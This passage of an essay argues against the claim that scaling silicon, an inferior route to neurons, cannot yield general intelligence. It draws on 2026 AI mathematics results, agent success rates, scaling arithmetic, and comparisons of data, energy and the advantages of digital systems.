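Even if neurons are a better route to general intelligence than silicon (C1), the sceptic still needs P3, the claim that scaling an inferior route will never produce general intelligence. This is false as a general rule, because inferior routes often reach their goal.

### Routes that were not the best

Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498 by sailing round Africa. The Suez Canal cut thousands of kilometres off the journey when it opened in 1869, but by then European ships had been using the longer route for more than 350 years. Steam locomotives usually turned less than a tenth of the energy in their coal into motion, while muscles convert about a quarter of the energy they use. Locomotives still replaced horses on long journeys because they could get energy from coal much faster than a horse could get it from food.

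Living things also get by with second-best designs. In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot, yet an eagle sees much more sharply.

P3 would also prove too much if it were a general rule. If only the best route could reach general intelligence, the existence of human brains would be enough to show that neurons are the best route, without any explanation of why animals lack transistors.

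### What would make P3 true

The sceptic therefore needs a specific reason why silicon would fall short. One possibility is that the ability of chips levels off below general intelligence, however many people use. Another is that general intelligence on silicon is possible in principle but would take more resources than anyone could supply. For example, it might need 10¹⁰⁰ chips, when the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

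Diminishing returns could lead to either problem. When researchers train a network to predict text, its average error tends to fall with computation roughly as

error = floor + a / Cᵇ

where C is the amount of computation, a and b are constants, and the floor is the error that no amount of computation would remove. An early fit by OpenAI researchers in 2020 had no floor and put b at about 0.05. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times as much computation. If general intelligence required an error below the floor, P3 would be true of that method, and if it required several more halvings, nobody could afford it. But nobody knows what error would correspond to general intelligence, and small reductions in error have gone along with large gains in what models can do.

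In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that such curves can flatten or break down, and that current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade. But they think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if large groups of AI systems work together. Levelling off there would be a coincidence, since food and childbirth helped to set the size of human brains and neither affects chips. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI.

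Stiefel and Coggan base their argument on energy use, describing a machine that would need 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. They assumed a thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail, but the saving could be much larger. A program that tracked every transistor in a pocket calculator would need far more computing power than one that simply added the numbers. Similarly, brains have to reason using electrical pulses and chemical signals, and some of what neurons do may be a workaround that chips don't need.

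Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year and algorithms become about three times as efficient. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years (10⁹ / 4⁶) and less than $1,000 in ten. The trend may not last that long, but a sceptic who relies on cost has to show that the task will remain too expensive, which is harder than showing that it is too expensive now.

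### What machines on silicon had done by December 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Some of the points are at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single line, the complex numbers whose real part is ½.

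On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof a day later. They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

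Alpöge guided the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that used some mathematics he had not mastered. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a remark by Fields Medalist James Maynard that no human yet fully understands the result. Progress had been fast. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found another new result while trying. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

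Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a human brain and a partnership with a computer reached the same theorem at about the same time, so both routes succeeded even if one was better.

Other results needed less human guidance. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics, three of which it later withdrew. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that a single unreleased model produced them. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and it used an average of three hours of computing per solution. It failed at most of the problems, but its successes included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

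That conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles like this one. Someone has to colour the towns on a map, and every road has a rule under which the colour of the town at one end fixes the colour of the town at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by colouring one town and following the roads. But if the best colouring breaks just a few rules, then according to the conjecture it can be NP-hard to find one that obeys even a small fraction of the rules, as long as there are enough colours. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has a fast method. The proof implies that for many practical problems, no fast program can do better than the standard approximate methods, unless all those hard problems turn out to have fast methods.

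A critic such as Atilgan, who sees AI systems as pattern matchers, could say that they only recombine what people have written. This objection has some merit. One of the October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that its proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with". But those people had not managed to put the ideas together, and much of human mathematics also consists of new combinations of old ideas.

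AI systems also complete long software tasks. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, whose 500,000 lines of code were moved from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. AI systems have found nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

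AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, succeed less reliably without human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails at 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks cannot yet replace a researcher. But success rates at least doubled in seven months, so the agents had not reached a ceiling in March.

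### Why observation outweighs the inference from evolution

The argument from evolution is a way to guess what silicon can do from what cells have not done with it. Once a machine has done a task, we no longer need to guess whether silicon can do it. Any limit on silicon's abilities must be high enough to allow a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or else apply to abilities that mathematics doesn't require.

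Suppose someone is 90% sure that silicon has a ceiling below general intelligence, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that machines had a 50% chance of doing this well in mathematics and programming if there is no such ceiling, and a 10% chance if there is one, because the ceiling might lie just above what they have done so far. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a ceiling fall to 9 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 1.8, and its probability falls from 90% to 64%. Other people would choose different inputs. By comparison, if r is 0.75%, the absence of silicon organisms changes the odds that silicon is the best route by less than 1%, and it is evidence about which route is better, not about whether there is a ceiling.

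Current AI models have not been shown to have general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so a sceptic can still argue that silicon will not provide the missing abilities.

### What machines still do badly

The missing part may be work that nobody can check automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Writing a Lean proof is the extreme case of a verifiable task, since a program either accepts or rejects the proof.

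AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers as evidence an experiment on AI research, presented as two early case studies. For each of two unpublished papers, the researchers gave the central question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for graphics processors, and internet access. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a conference.

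They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were bad at deciding which ideas deserved a week of computing and at noticing when an approach had failed. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". One agent reviewed its own paper ten times and never recommended acceptance, but it did not fix the main problems. Neither agent spent half of its budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

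Two papers are a small sample. The graders had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them stricter, and one of them was also an author of the experiment. OpenAI has since built stronger models. Still, the failures were clear, and OpenAI's own measurements show similarly uneven results. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely left high-level planning to agents.

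These failures are poor evidence against silicon as a material, because the successful proofs and the failed research ran on the same kinds of chip. Training is a more likely cause. Developers can have a model attempt millions of problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever worked, but it may take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Kokotajlo took seriously a similar argument about practising on a million companies. A sceptic who replies that good judgement depends on something only brains have would need evidence beyond the fact that machines currently lack good judgement. Understanding AI allows that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

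### How much of this came from scaling

C2 is only about scaling, so a sceptic could accept everything machines have done and say that new methods deserve the credit.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* takes the opposite view, that scale was the main reason for progress from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to GPT-6. It relies on the "Bitter Lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But the essay offers no measurements, and Sutton's lesson doesn't imply that one method will always be enough, because someone has to invent the methods that make good use of computation.

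The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use allow a rough division. Over the past decade, the computation that a dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, so raw computation grew about 3.75-fold. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same performance took a third of the computation. Multiplied together, these give about 11-fold growth a year in effective computation. Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms show how much each contributed:

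ln 3.75 / ln 11.25 ≈ 0.55

By this measure, about 55% of the growth came from more computation and 45% from better algorithms. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, which is a higher estimate, their share rises to about 58%. Most of the improvement came from many small changes that arguably left the basic method intact.

Early language models mainly learned to predict the next word of existing text. Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Models now also work through a problem at length before answering, so they can use more computation on harder questions. Both techniques need a lot of computation, but neither is simply a larger version of earlier methods, and the mathematical results probably depended on both. The record is therefore strong evidence that silicon can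 support very capable models, but weaker evidence that scaling alone would have been enough. Sceptics may well be right that more computation is not enough, but that is not an objection to silicon, because the new methods run on the same chips.

### Data and energy compared with a human's

We can check the claim that brains learn from far less data by comparing people with existing language models, without needing a silicon organism. Makers of the newest models publish little about their training data, but Meta gave unusually full figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 13-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, so the model was trained on about 100,000 times as much language.

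Children also learn by looking. Each optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte a second, so a child's eyes send the brain more than 100 terabytes in 16,000 waking hours, about the first four years of life. Fifteen trillion tokens of text are only about 60 terabytes. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people who are born blind still learn to talk and reason, so vision can't account for the whole difference.

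Another common reply, that evolution had already trained the brain, can be only partly true. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, while the brain has some 200 trillion synapses. Genes can pass on a general layout and good ways of learning, but not what each connection should store. Brains probably learn more efficiently than current AI systems, and nobody fully understands how.

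Learning efficiency matters less when data is plentiful. An inefficient learner that can read most of the internet may know more than an efficient one that reads a few thousand books. Efficiency matters more where experience is scarce, as in a new field of research. Models can pick up a new rule from one or two examples in a prompt, but this leaves their parameters unchanged, so they may need the examples again next time.

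Training a large AI model also takes far more energy than running a brain. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of graphics-processor time to train, and each processor draws up to 700 watts, which makes about 22 million kilowatt-hours for the processors alone. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly a six-thousandth as much. Training has become more demanding since, because the computation in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year.

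However, every human brain has to learn separately, while developers train a model once and copy it. If 6,000 copies of Llama 3.1 were each as useful as one educated person, the energy spent on teaching would be about equal. (Llama 3.1 was not that useful, but the same arithmetic applies to better models.)

In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that clusters of processors need to run large language models, though a cluster answers many people at once, so the power used per person is much smaller. He argues that evolution optimised brains for energy efficiency and continuous learning, which AI still lacks. Although he criticises scaling, he expects silicon to work. He proposes a different design, based on how groups of neurons fire, that would run on silicon memory chips.

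The cost has proved affordable for particular tasks. An early version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open mathematical problems, and thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total. That excludes the cost of training the model. Heavy use is much more expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, whereas a day's food for a brain costs less than a dollar. The researchers evidently found the agents worth having, since their median answer in a survey was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months.

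### Whether intelligence needs living tissue

In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that brains are not literally computers because nobody can program them. Programming something means changing its parts freely to reach a goal. Evolution does not program brains, because it has no goals and the genome does not specify synapse strengths. Learning does not program them either, because synapses change through biological processes that the animal cannot direct at will; Brette's example is that a cat cannot program itself to play chess.

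Networks of very simple model neurons can carry out any logical function, which a defender of the computer comparison might cite as support. Brette replies that they can do so only if someone chooses the right connections. A heap of transistors is not a computer, even though it could also carry out any function if someone wired it correctly.

This is a reasonable objection to the word "computer", and it conflicts with Agüera y Arcas's view that brains are computers "very literally". But it has little bearing on P3, because computers might still be able to do what brains do even if brains are not computers, just as aircraft can fly without being birds. Brette's account of evolution also weakens the case for P1. If evolution only selects among random and mostly unspecific changes, there is less reason to expect that it would have found silicon.

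A stronger claim would be that living tissue affects intelligence through some process that no computer can calculate. Neurons are more complicated than the units in an artificial network. They respond to many chemicals, rewire themselves and keep themselves alive. Some of this is upkeep, like a computer's power supply, and some of it must matter for thought. Nobody has shown that any of it is impossible to calculate, although doing so may take a lot of computation. Living tissue is also not enough for general intelligence, since mice have living neurons but lack general intelligence.

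Some arguments for living tissue are about consciousness, or having experiences such as pain or the sight of red, whereas C2 is about general intelligence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, ties consciousness to the processes that keep a body alive. He may be right, but a machine could still have general intelligence without feeling anything. Unlike a simulated storm, which produces no rain, a proof found by a computer is a real proof.

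Roli and colleagues' claim that only organisms have agency is harder to classify because it depends on what agency means. A machine might solve problems without agency if the word means caring about one's own survival. If it means choosing and pursuing goals in unfamiliar situations, general intelligence does require it, and people can test whether machines have it. In the research experiment, which is one such test, the agents did badly, but they chose experiments and carried them out for days. That would be odd if chips were incapable of any agency.

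### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Comparing materials only by energy and data leaves out several things that digital systems do better. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow with more computation. Some of the limits in the last column are theirs, and the rest are obvious from how the systems work.

| Advantage | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Experiments in the physical world still take time |
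| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along more lines at once | Diminishing returns |
| Memory | Memorising large parts of the internet | Recall can be wrong |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer | The new computer has to be powerful enough |
| Exact copying | Backing up, pausing and multiplying a trained system | Copies share the same mistakes |
| Sharing experience | Combining what many copies have learned | Watching someone else act may not teach what causes what |

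Brains can't make up for these differences by being efficient. A person who spends 20 years becoming an expert can pass on only part of what they know, slowly, by talking and writing.

High speed may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep ideas about the world because they can take in and express so little that they have to work out what matters. A machine that can take in everything might never need to do this, and so might not learn how. Models trained on human writing seem to use human ideas, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough.

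Substrate independence is another problem for P3. If engineers find a better material than silicon, they can move a trained network to it and keep what the network has learned. So even if silicon could take AI only part of the way to general intelligence, developers would not have to start over.
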